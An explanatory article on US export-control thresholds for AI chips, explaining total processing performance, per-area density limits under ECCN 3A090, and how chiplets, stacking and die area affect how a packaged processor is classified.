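# Compute thresholds for AI chips and how packaging affects them

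## What does a compute threshold count when a chip is made of several dies?

A compute threshold is the amount of computing power that someone may sell, export or use before a law or regulation imposes a duty on them. The United States has the most detailed set for hardware. Since October 2022, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, has required sellers to get a licence for AI chips above a certain performance if the buyer is in China. The European Union places extra duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a certain number of operations.

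For a hardware threshold, the obvious thing to measure is "the chip". That term was precise enough when most processors were one piece of silicon in one housing, but many leading AI processors now combine several pieces, side by side or stacked. Measuring one piece gives a different number from measuring the whole assembly, even though the product is the same.

### Why governments limit hardware

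*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control hardware more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip sits in one place, its holder can keep others from using it, and any capacity one user occupies is unavailable to everyone else. Officials can also count chips and read their specifications. Large clusters are hard to hide because they draw so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking.

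Few firms make these chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for manufacturing processes of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. The Dutch company ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC relies on. A rule that binds a handful of companies therefore covers most of the world's supply, at least for now. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the market could change. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks the period in which concentration makes such rules workable is already getting shorter.

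Counting hardware also leaves out a lot. An inspector can find a data centre without learning which models run in it, and some specialised AI systems perform impressively with far less computing power than the largest models need.

### Rates, totals and the things they apply to

A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, while the work that goes into training a model is measured as the total number of operations over the whole run. A regulator who knows a cluster's speed can still work out whether it could train a model of a given size.

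Ansari gives an example of a threshold on computing speed and one on total computation. US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required reports on computing clusters faster than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A cluster running at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would take 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or about 28 hours, to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cluster a tenth as fast would take just under twelve days. A limit on speed therefore slows a training run but doesn't cap its total computation unless something also limits the time.

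Regulators can apply these quantities to different objects, such as chips or data centres. The US figures for chips come from ECCN 3A090, the US control list entry for advanced AI chips. Its text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The figures use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak arithmetic speed that accounts for the number of bits each operation handles. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that limits how much computing power a data centre may offer without a licence to companies headquartered in China and certain other places.

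| Object | Quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Die (one piece of silicon) | Transistors, estimated from the die's area | Foundries add up these estimates to test a finished package against a limit of 30 billion |
| Package or circuit board | Peak rate | TPP of 4,800 |
| Area of silicon | Peak rate per mm² | 5.92 TPP per mm², for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 |
| Data centre, or several linked ones | Summed peak rate | 12,000,000 TPP |
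| Training run | Total operations | 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU's AI Act |

Splitting a chip into several dies complicates the thresholds in the first three rows. It doesn't change the data-centre figure, which equals 2,500 chips at exactly the 4,800 threshold, or the number of operations in a training run.

### From wafer to package

The US per-area limit covers only logic dies with non-planar transistors. A die is a rectangular piece cut from a silicon disc, or wafer, after transistors have been built on it. In older, planar transistors, current flows through a flat channel with a control electrode, the gate, on top. In non-planar transistors, the channel stands up from the surface and the gate wraps around several of its sides, which gives better control of the current at small sizes. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, non-planar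 transistors are typically made with processes of 16 nanometres or below.

Lithography is one of two limits on the size of a die. The machine projects the circuit pattern through a mask, called the reticle, onto one patch of the wafer at a time. The largest standard patch measures 33 by 26 mm, or 858 mm². *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) uses this area in its cost model for multi-die chips. *Fovea* (2026), a study of how to lay out wafer-sized processors, still treats this patch as the maximum size for each die.

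The reticle limit applies to a single exposure, so a firm can make a larger chip by connecting several exposures, though this takes extra work. Cerebras repeats a 525 mm² pattern across the wafer, then uses an offset exposure to add wiring across the borders between the patches. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) gives the area of the resulting chip as 46,255 mm², about 54 times the ordinary maximum.

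The other constraint is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall across the wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. Graening and colleagues estimate yield as

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{D_0 A_C}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where D<sub>0</sub> is the number of defects per unit of area, A<sub>C</sub> is the part of the die in which a defect would cause a fault, and α describes how strongly defects cluster. They assume 0.5 defects per cm² and, for a 3-nanometre process, count 70 per cent of the die as vulnerable. With α set to 2 for illustration, an 800 mm² die yields about 17 per cent, a 400 mm² die 35 per cent and an 89 mm² die 75 per cent. Actual products do better than this, since designers add spare circuits and can switch off faulty ones.

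The gain from cutting a design in half comes from testing the halves and throwing out the bad ones before assembly. Without testing, two 400 mm² halves would both work only 12 per cent of the time, which is worse than the single large die. With testing, on the same assumptions, the manufacturer uses about 2,300 mm² of wafer for each working processor, before any losses in assembly, compared with 4,600 mm² for the single large die.

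Dies designed to work together in this way are called chiplets. Graening and colleagues modelled an 800 mm² processor split into 4 to 64 chiplets. The cheapest arrangement they show at 3 nanometres has nine chiplets of about 88 mm². At 40 nanometres, where silicon costs much less, it has four of 200 mm². Splitting the processor further adds more in joining and testing costs than it saves through better yield. *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*, by Loh and Swaminathan of AMD, reports that a 32-core AMD server processor cost about 40 per cent less than a hypothetical single-die version.

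Chiplets also let a designer mix manufacturing processes. AMD's next server processor put the computing cores on 7-nanometre dies and the input and output circuits, which gain little from finer processes, on a cheaper 12-nanometre die. A package could also combine non-planar dies with older planar ones. The US area measure would then count only part of the package's logic silicon.

### Side by side or stacked

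The package is the finished unit, with its dies, connections and cooling surface. How well the dies work as one processor depends on the wiring between them. Ordinary package wiring carries tens of gigabytes per second between two dies, according to Loh and Swaminathan, but memory for an AI processor needs hundreds.

The usual remedy is an interposer, a slab of silicon that lies under the dies and carries thousands of fine parallel wires. It typically has no transistors. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging because the dies sit side by side on another piece of silicon. AMD's MI100 accelerator has one computing die and four memory stacks on an interposer, with a peak memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. The interposer must extend under everything it connects, so it too can exceed the reticle limit and need the same kind of stitching that Cerebras uses. A cheaper option is a silicon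 bridge, a small piece of silicon that spans only the border between two dies. AMD's later MI200 has two computing dies and eight memory stacks, and a bridge links each stack to a computing die.

In 3D packaging, the manufacturer stacks working dies. Tiny solder balls called microbumps can join them at spacings of tens of micrometres. Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The insulating surfaces of the two dies bond first, and then their copper contacts fuse at a higher temperature. This reduces the spacing to single-digit micrometres, so many more connections fit in the same area. AMD has used hybrid bonding to add a cache die on top of a processor die, which tripled the processor's largest cache. AMD also placed blank silicon over the processor's cores to carry their heat to the cooler.

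The most common 3D component in AI hardware is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies joined by vertical wires through the silicon. It usually sits beside the processor in the same package. Graening and colleagues describe Nvidia's A100 as one GPU die with six HBM stacks. If each stack held eight memory dies, as in Loh and Swaminathan's example, the package would contain at least 49 dies, only one of which would do the AI arithmetic. The number of dies is therefore a poor guide to computing power. CSET reports from a BIS briefing that US officials exclude separate memory stacks from the area when calculating performance per mm².

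### One processor drawn three ways

An imaginary processor has 850 mm² of logic and a TPP of 5,000. Its designer could make it as one die, just inside the reticle limit, or as two 425 mm² dies, either placed side by side on an interposer or bonded in a stack. The comparison assumes that the links between the halves take up no area, that both halves run at full speed, and that the memory is the same in each design. None of these assumptions quite holds in practice, since links need space and a stack is harder to cool, but they keep the transistors identical across the three designs. In the table, "footprint" is the area the logic covers when seen from above.

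| | One large die | Two dies side by side | Two dies stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TPP of the package | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| TPP of each die | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Logic die area, summed (mm²) | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Footprint of the logic (mm²) | 850 | 850 | 425 |
| TPP per mm² of die area | 5.88 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| TPP per mm² of footprint | 5.88 | 5.88 | 11.76 |

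Suppose a regulator sets the limit at a TPP of 4,800 per chip. If "chip" means the package, all three versions exceed the limit. If it means the die, only the single large die does, so the designer can avoid the limit by splitting her processor into two dies. Suppose the limit is instead 5.92 TPP per mm². All three versions are just under it if the regulator divides by the area of the dies. If the regulator divides by footprint, the stacked version is at about twice the limit and the other two are unchanged.

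The US rules count the whole assembly. CSET explains that exporters must calculate both measures at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, and that density is TPP divided by the total area of all the non-planar logic dies. On that reading, the three versions count as the same product, with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 5.88. Putting the two halves in separate packages on one board would not help the designer either.

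Before assembly, though, each half is a separate item. CSET notes that a chip's TPP can change between the factory that makes the die and the one that packages it. It rises when several dies go into one package, and it can fall when there is only one, because manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging. Measured alone, one of the 425 mm² halves has a TPP of 2,500 and falls under 3A090.b, which has lighter licensing requirements than 3A090.a, the category that covers the finished processor. A foundry that ships bare dies may never learn which category of product its customer intends to sell. When the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules in January 2025, one reason it gave was that a customer could order dies with a modest TPP and then have a different company package them into a product above the threshold.

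## How do US rules measure the performance of one chip?

Exporters can work out total processing performance (TPP), the quantity behind the 4,800 limit, from a chip's data sheet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which rewrote the original controls of 2022, defines it as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the product. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on this operation because they work by multiplying large matrices. Manufacturers usually count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so an exporter can use the data-sheet figure in place of 2 × MacTOPS in the formula. If a chip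 has several processing units, the exporter calculates TPP for each and adds the results.

### Bit length and sparsity

Most AI chips run faster on shorter numbers. Hardware that multiplies one pair of 16-bit numbers can often multiply two pairs of 8-bit numbers in the same time. A data sheet gives several speeds for the same chip, so whether the chip exceeded a limit on operations per second would depend on which speed the regulator picked. Multiplying each speed by its bit length removes most of this difference. In the Bureau's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

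Nvidia rates its A100, released in 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. Both rates give a TPP of 4,992, which is 4 per cent over the limit. The later H100 performs about 989 trillion at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 15,800. *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, in the Khaleej Times, gives a matching estimate. A January 2025 rule, since rescinded, capped many countries at 790 million TPP. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies equated that to nearly 50,000 H100s.

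A chip's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds can give different TPPs, and the exporter must use the higher one. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 900 trillion at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800 by the 16-bit figure and 7,200 by the 8-bit one. If a chip multiplies numbers of different lengths, such as a 16-bit number by a 4-bit one, the longer input sets the bit length. The length of the running total, which is often 32 bits, doesn't count.

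Exporters also have to ignore the speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero. The A100 can skip half the multiplications if two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are zero, so Nvidia advertises twice the speed for that case. Using that figure would put the chip's TPP at 9,984. But the figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip never performs, and it applies only to models that developers have trimmed to fit the pattern.

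TPP is a theoretical maximum. The exporter has to calculate it from the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, even though real programs run slower, often because the processor is waiting for data. This makes TPP easy to check, but TPP doesn't measure how fast data reaches the processor, so two chips with the same TPP can have very different memory.

The table below applies the formula to the manufacturers' dense 16-bit ratings. Figures are rounded. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory.

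| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

### The first test and the chips designed around it

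The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCN 3A090, with a presumption that officials would deny most licence applications. The Bureau said it was concerned that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to run surveillance systems.

Under this first version, a chip needed a licence only if its speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting memory. These connections matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must repeatedly combine their results. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

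But because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, a designer could avoid the requirement by making a chip that met only one. Nvidia kept the A100's computing speed, cut its links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 the same way from the H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes per second. The H800 had more than three times the rule's TPP threshold, but Nvidia could still sell it to Chinese buyers without a licence.

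The buyer lost no performance when using a chip on its own, but could lose some when using many together. In a large training run, moving the same data between chips would take 1.5 times as long on A800s as on A100s, and 2.25 times as long on H800s as on H100s. Engineers can avoid some of this delay by having the chips calculate while the data moves, so the run slows down only when the transfers take longer than the calculations.

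In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the interconnect condition, so a TPP of 4,800 became enough on its own to require a licence, and the A800 and H800 now needed one. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023), a law-firm note, describes performance density, or TPP per mm² of die area, as the replacement for interconnect speed. The density measure covers some chips with a TPP below 4,800.

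The revision also simplified the entry, which in 2022 had four sub-paragraphs for its performance test. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, but said it had changed the text of 3A090 to simplify the calculations.

A chip's intended market still affects how the rules treat it. If its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres, 3A090 doesn't apply until TPP reaches 4,800. At or above that, such a chip may qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. 3A090 can therefore cover a data-centre processor with a TPP of 3,000 but not a gaming processor with the same TPP.

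### What the H20 could still do

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, where one of the lower control bands begins, and its die is large enough that it also falls below the per-area limits. It has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but faster memory.

Fast memory matters most during inference, when a trained model is answering users. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and in a standard dense model the chip has to read all the weights from memory to produce each token. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read all of it about 57 times per second and the H100 about 48 times, so those are the most tokens per second each chip could produce for a single user.

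The H20's slower arithmetic hardly matters here. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total. The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it finishes these in about half a millisecond. Reading the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds, so the processing units are idle for most of that time.

The comparison changes with many users because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. On the same assumptions, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100, so the H100 starts to benefit from its higher TPP above about 37 users. This estimate excludes the memory traffic for each user's conversation, which grows with the length of the text and restores some of the H20's advantage.

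Training is different because the chip processes many tokens together and can reuse each weight many times. The same is true when a model reads a long prompt. The H20 is much slower than the H100 at this work, as its low TPP indicates. But TPP badly understates how well the H20 can generate answers for a moderate number of users.

In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The notice in effect added a bandwidth test that 3A090 lacked, but it applied to one company and left the general definition unchanged.

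### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a limit on memory bandwidth in a rule that relaxed the controls, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule put into effect President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

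The new figures, a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, determine how officials treat a licence application. The TPP limit of 4,800 still determines whether a data-centre chip needs a licence, whatever its density. Officials consider exports to China or Macau case by case if the chip is below both new figures, but start from a presumption of denial if it reaches either one. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so a company re-exporting the same chip from a third country still faces the presumption of denial.

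The MI325X is below both limits, though its TPP is less than 1 per cent below the maximum. A second limit is useful because TPP does not measure memory bandwidth. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but about 43 per cent more bandwidth.

The rule's total for memory bandwidth includes both high-bandwidth memory inside the package and ordinary graphics memory outside it. If a chip reaches some memory through its links to other chips, the exporter may count that traffic as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, but must count it. Moving memory out of the package therefore doesn't lower the total.

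Applicants must also declare the following:

- interconnect bandwidth, which returns as a reported figure with no limit attached
- the capacity of the memory inside the package
- peak power consumption when the chip runs at its maximum TPP
- the reasons for any change in the specifications since the product's launch

Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, though it may test only a representative sample. It must confirm the TPP, both bandwidth figures and the memory capacity. The rule doesn't list peak power among the figures to confirm, which leaves a gap if officials ever want to use power to check claimed performance.

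The rules also use TPP to measure a sales quota. The total TPP of a product that a company exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the total it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If the product doesn't change, this is the same as counting chips. The applicant must also show that the exports won't delay American orders or take up manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve them.

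None of this closes the gap that the H20 exposed, because the bandwidth figure matters only once a chip needs a licence. Another company could design a new chip with a low TPP, a low density and very fast memory that stays outside 3A090, unless the government sent that company a notice like the one it sent Nvidia.

### Is the "integrated circuit" the die or the package?

All these figures apply to an "integrated circuit", so a chip's result can depend on whether that term means one die or the whole package. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two large computing dies in one package, with a combined TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, both well above the January 2026 figures. Each die alone would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, both below those figures. If the rule counted each die separately, a generation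 of chips that it leaves under a presumption of denial would be eligible for case-by-case review.

The regulation's text supports counting performance across the whole package. Under the 2023 definition, exporters add up TPP over all the processing units on the integrated circuit. For examples of integrated circuits, 3A090 refers to a note in an older entry, 3A001.a, which lists multichip and three-dimensional circuits alongside single-die ones. The export regulations define a multichip circuit as two or more single-die circuits bonded to a common base, and a three-dimensional circuit as a set of dies or device layers with vertical connections through them or through an interposer. These definitions cover both 2.5D and 3D packages, so the exporter has to sum TPP over the computing dies in either.

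The January 2026 rule's use of the MI325X as an example also suggests that the limit applies to the whole package. AMD builds the MI325X from eight computing dies stacked on four larger base dies. Each computing die has a TPP of about 2,600, and the package has about 20,900. A limit of 21,000 is just above the package's TPP and would make little sense as a limit on one die.

Some of the wording also treats a bare die as an integrated circuit (IC), so that one package can contain several. The notes to the January 2026 rule refer to "other ICs on the same package" and call memory inside the package "copackaged DRAM ICs". In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote of integrated circuits "packaged or unpackaged".

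The two usages are compatible if "integrated circuit" can mean either a bare die or a packaged chip. A bare die is an integrated circuit when a foundry ships it, and it becomes part of a larger one when another company packages it. The exporter then measures the performance of whatever it exports. For finished products, this agrees with CSET's account, in which exporters calculate performance at the highest level of integration.

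Interconnect bandwidth is the same whether the die or the package is treated as the integrated circuit, because the link between two dies in a package doesn't count either way. If each die is a circuit, the link is excluded as traffic to another circuit in the same package. If the package is the circuit, the link is internal and isn't one of its inputs or outputs.

CSET also says that the calculation extends to a whole circuit board, but the definitions give this less support. Two separate packages soldered to a board don't obviously form a multichip integrated circuit, and the formula sums only over units "on the integrated circuit". A separate entry, 4A090, covers computers and electronic assemblies, but only those containing chips that 3A090 already controls. Adding up the dies in one package follows from the text, but adding up several smaller chips on one board seems to depend on how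 the Bureau interprets its rules.

The November 2026 rule appears not to change this method. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the main changes concern the countries that need licences, remote access to data centres, and the companies that design, make and package advanced chips. The rule's data-centre limit is a sum of TPP across many chips, so it relies on an already agreed figure for each chip.

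## How does the per-area limit treat chiplets and stacked dies?

A limit on the TPP of each chip doesn't stop a buyer from ordering more chips. Suppose Nvidia had split the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992, into three separately packaged chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, well under the limit of 4,800, and a customer who bought three times as many could build a cluster with the same total TPP.

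BIS added performance density, measured in TPP per mm², in October 2023 to catch chips split into smaller dies. Splitting a chip doesn't change its performance density, because performance and area fall in the same proportion. The A100 has an 826 mm² die and a density of about 6.0 TPP per mm², and each third of it would have the same density.

A density limit alone would also catch many products that BIS did not want to control, because a small gaming chip can do as much arithmetic per mm² as a large data-centre one. BIS therefore applies the density tests only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, and it exempts chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Many older chips fall below the density limits because coarser manufacturing processes fit fewer transistors into each mm². Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 on an 815 mm² die, or about 2.5 per mm²,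 which is too low to need a licence.

Chips with a TPP below 1,600 fall outside 3A090 at any density. A quarter of an A100, for example, would have a TPP of 1,248. To match a full A100, a buyer would need four such chips in separate packages, each with its own memory and power supply, and data that moves within a single die on the A100 would have to travel between packages.

### The limits in 3A090.a and 3A090.b

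3A090 puts processors in two categories, with stricter licensing for 3A090.a than for 3A090.b. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) list the density limits in their work on GPUs. The table combines these with the limit that depends only on TPP. A chip falls in a category if it meets the criteria in any of that category's rows, and a chip that qualifies for both is classified as 3A090.a.

| Category | TPP | TPP per mm² |
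|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The two 3A090.b rows overlap, so a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 4 meets both. The last row adds chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, which BIS controls only if their density is at least twice the minimum for chips with a higher TPP.

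The main advantage of being classified under 3A090.b is access to the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), an exporter who wants to use the exception for China must notify the agency, which then has 25 calendar days to require a licence application. BIS warns that it may require one even if the chip's figures qualify, depending on the quantity, the buyer and the intended use.

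The notification has to include the chip's density, which a reseller may not know. A reseller can get TPP from a data sheet, but many data sheets omit the die area needed to calculate the density. BIS asks such resellers for permission to contact the designer, and says it will probably already have the figure.

The densities below use Nvidia's ratings for dense matrices and the area of each die.

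| Nvidia chip | Die area (mm²) | TPP | TPP per mm² | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 815 | 2,000 | 2.5 | None |
| A100 | 826 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 814 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 294 | 1,940 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| L2 | 294 | 1,544 | 5.2 | None |
| L20 | 609 | 1,912 | 3.1 | None |
| H20 | 814 | 2,368 | 2.9 | None |

The L4 is a small data-centre chip that the TPP limit alone would not cover. Nvidia introduced the L2, L20 and H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and each falls just below a different threshold. The L2 is below the minimum TPP of 1,600, the L20 is below the density limit of 3.2, and the H20 is below the TPP of 2,400 at which the density limit drops to 1.6.

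Nvidia also uses the L4's die in the RTX 4070, a gaming card with a TPP of about 1,870 and a density of about 6.3. Those figures would put the card in 3A090.a if Nvidia sold it for data centres, but it needs no licence under 3A090 because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

### What counts as die area

The regulation divides TPP by "applicable die area", which covers all logic dies made with "a process node that uses a non-planar transistor architecture". Exporters asked BIS how to apply this to chips with several dies, and the agency answered in its FAQ of 29 December 2023:

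- Exporters count the whole of a logic die, including any SRAM on it. (SRAM is the fast memory that designers build into a processor, mostly for caches.)
- In a package of chiplets, they count only the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors and leave out the planar ones.
- They leave out all high-bandwidth memory, because BIS regards it as memory and not logic.
- When a manufacturer stacks logic on logic, they count the area of every level.

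BIS said it knew of no single logic die that combined planar and non-planar transistors. It offered to respond to concrete examples of such dies and invited examples of 3D stacks.

Counting the base dies in a stacked chip can cut its performance density by more than half, as AMD's MI325X shows. Its eight computing dies, roughly 115 mm² each, sit on four base dies of roughly 370 mm² each. The base dies hold cache and connections and do none of the AI arithmetic, but TSMC makes them with non-planar transistors, so their area counts. The total is about 2,400 mm², and the package's TPP of 20,912 gives a density of about 8.7. Counting only the computing dies would give about 23. The MI325X is in 3A090.a either way because of its TPP, but the category of a smaller chip with the same construction could depend on whether the base dies count.

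The FAQ does not specify whether the area of a separate die containing only SRAM counts. AMD already stacks such cache dies on some of its processors. SRAM on a logic die counts, and memory dies in an HBM stack don't, so an exporter could argue either way about a cache die made with a non-planar process.

*Chiplet-Gym* (2024), a program that searches for good layouts of chiplet-based AI processors, uses a realistic split of chiplet area, with 40 per cent for computing circuits, 40 per cent for SRAM and the rest for control and communication. An 800 mm² die with those proportions and a TPP of 4,000 has a density of 5.0, so it falls in 3A090.b. If the designer moves all the SRAM to a cache die stacked on top, the processor die shrinks to 480 mm². The density stays at 5.0 if the cache die counts as logic. If it doesn't, the density rises to 8.3 and the chip moves to 3A090.a with no change in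 its computing power.

HBM may raise a similar question. The die at the bottom of each HBM4 stack manages the data moving in and out, and memory makers have begun to use non-planar logic processes for it. BIS has said that the whole stack, including the bottom die, is excluded from the die area. But it said so before HBM4 reached the market, and it might decide differently if a designer put AI arithmetic in the bottom die.

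The guidance still appears to be in force. BIS has changed 3A090 since 2023. For example, the January 2025 rule (Federal Register, 2025) added a note to 3A090.a about how to classify chips from foundries. The summary of BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions no change to density or die area. The categories also remain in use. The National Law Review reports that the new data-centre control covers everything in 3A090 except 3A090.c, which covers HBM, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a continuing presumption that certain chips belong in 3A090.a. However, a summary can omit a small edit to a definition, and BIS can revise an FAQ without issuing a new rule.

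### What if all the logic is planar?

A chip with only planar logic has an applicable die area of zero, so calculating its density would require dividing by zero. The FAQ doesn't address this case.

An exporter could argue that the chip has no density, so it can't meet any density limit and needs a licence only if its TPP reaches 4,800. A strict official could reply that density grows without limit as the area shrinks towards zero, which would put every planar data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more in 3A090.a. The exporter's reading fits the rule's purpose better, because BIS was trying to leave older technology such as planar transistors alone.

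Planar chips can reach these performance levels. Google's first TPU, an AI processor built on a planar 28-nanometre process, performs 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 736. Four of them in one package would have a TPP of 2,944, and six would have 4,416.

Adding a small non-planar die to a package of planar dies could take the package from uncontrolled to the strictest category. This is because TPP includes every processing unit in the package, whatever its transistor type, but the area includes only non-planar logic. Suppose a designer adds a 50 mm² non-planar control die to the package of four TPUs. The TPP hardly changes, but the area goes from zero to 50 mm², so the density becomes about 59, ten times the limit for 3A090.a.

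Few designers are likely to run into this, because they usually put the AI arithmetic on their most advanced dies and use planar silicon for supporting parts such as interposers. In those packages, leaving out the planar area is sensible because it stops designers from lowering the density by adding cheap, old silicon.

### Adding dies and stacking them

A data-centre die with an area of 800 mm² and a TPP of 1,600 has a performance density of 2.0. Each identical die added to the package adds another 1,600 TPP and 800 mm², so the package's TPP rises but its performance density stays at 2.0.

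| Dies in the package | TPP | Counted area (mm²) | TPP per mm² | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 800 | 2.0 | None |
| 2 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 2.0 | 3A090.b |
| 3 | 4,800 | 2,400 | 2.0 | 3A090.a |

The results are the same whether the manufacturer stacks the dies or sets them side by side. A single die has enough TPP for the density tests to apply, but it would need a density of 3.2 to fail. Two dies exceed 2,400 TPP, where a density of 1.6 is enough to fail. Three dies reach 4,800 TPP, where the chip fails regardless of density.

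The per-area limit counts the silicon area on every level of a stack, so packaging doesn't affect density, the amount of arithmetic a design does per mm² of modern silicon. Stacking identical dies leaves density unchanged, while better chip design and finer manufacturing processes raise it.

Measuring area by footprint would change the classification of some stacks. Suppose two 600 mm² dies, each with a TPP of 2,000, are bonded one on top of the other. The package has a TPP of 4,000. BIS's method gives an area of 1,200 mm² and a density of 3.3, so the package falls in 3A090.b. If exporters divided by the 600 mm² footprint instead, the density would be 6.7 and the package would fall in 3A090.a.

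3A090's per-area limit for logic counts the area of every level of silicon, but BIS uses footprint for HBM. Since December 2024, its HBM limit has divided the memory's bandwidth by the area of the package or stack, so adding levels doesn't lower the result.

### Could a designer add area to avoid the limits?

Because density is performance divided by area, a designer can lower it by making a chip bigger without making it faster. The H20 is partly an example, since Nvidia builds it on the same 814 mm² die as the H100 even though its TPP is much lower. A new die with the H20's TPP and the H100's density would measure only about 120 mm² and fall under 3A090.a.

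The table of limits can be rearranged to show the highest TPP that a data-centre chip with a given area of non-planar logic can have without falling under 3A090.

| Non-planar logic area (mm²) | TPP must stay below |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 1,600 |
| 500 to 750 | 3.2 × area |
| 750 to 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 1.6 × area |
| More than 3,000 | 4,800 |

A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more needs at least 1,500 mm² of logic to stay within the per-area limit. A single standard exposure can't make a die larger than 858 mm², so such a chip needs several dies or the kind of stitching that Cerebras uses. A chip with one standard die has to stay under 2,400, and the H20, at 2,368, is close to that maximum.

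A chip with a TPP of 4,700, just under the limit that applies at any density, falls outside 3A090.a once its logic area exceeds 794 mm², which still fits on one die. At the A100's density, the circuits would take up 778 mm², so the designer would need only 2 per cent more area. At the H100's density, they would take up about 242 mm², so the designer would have to more than triple the die's area.

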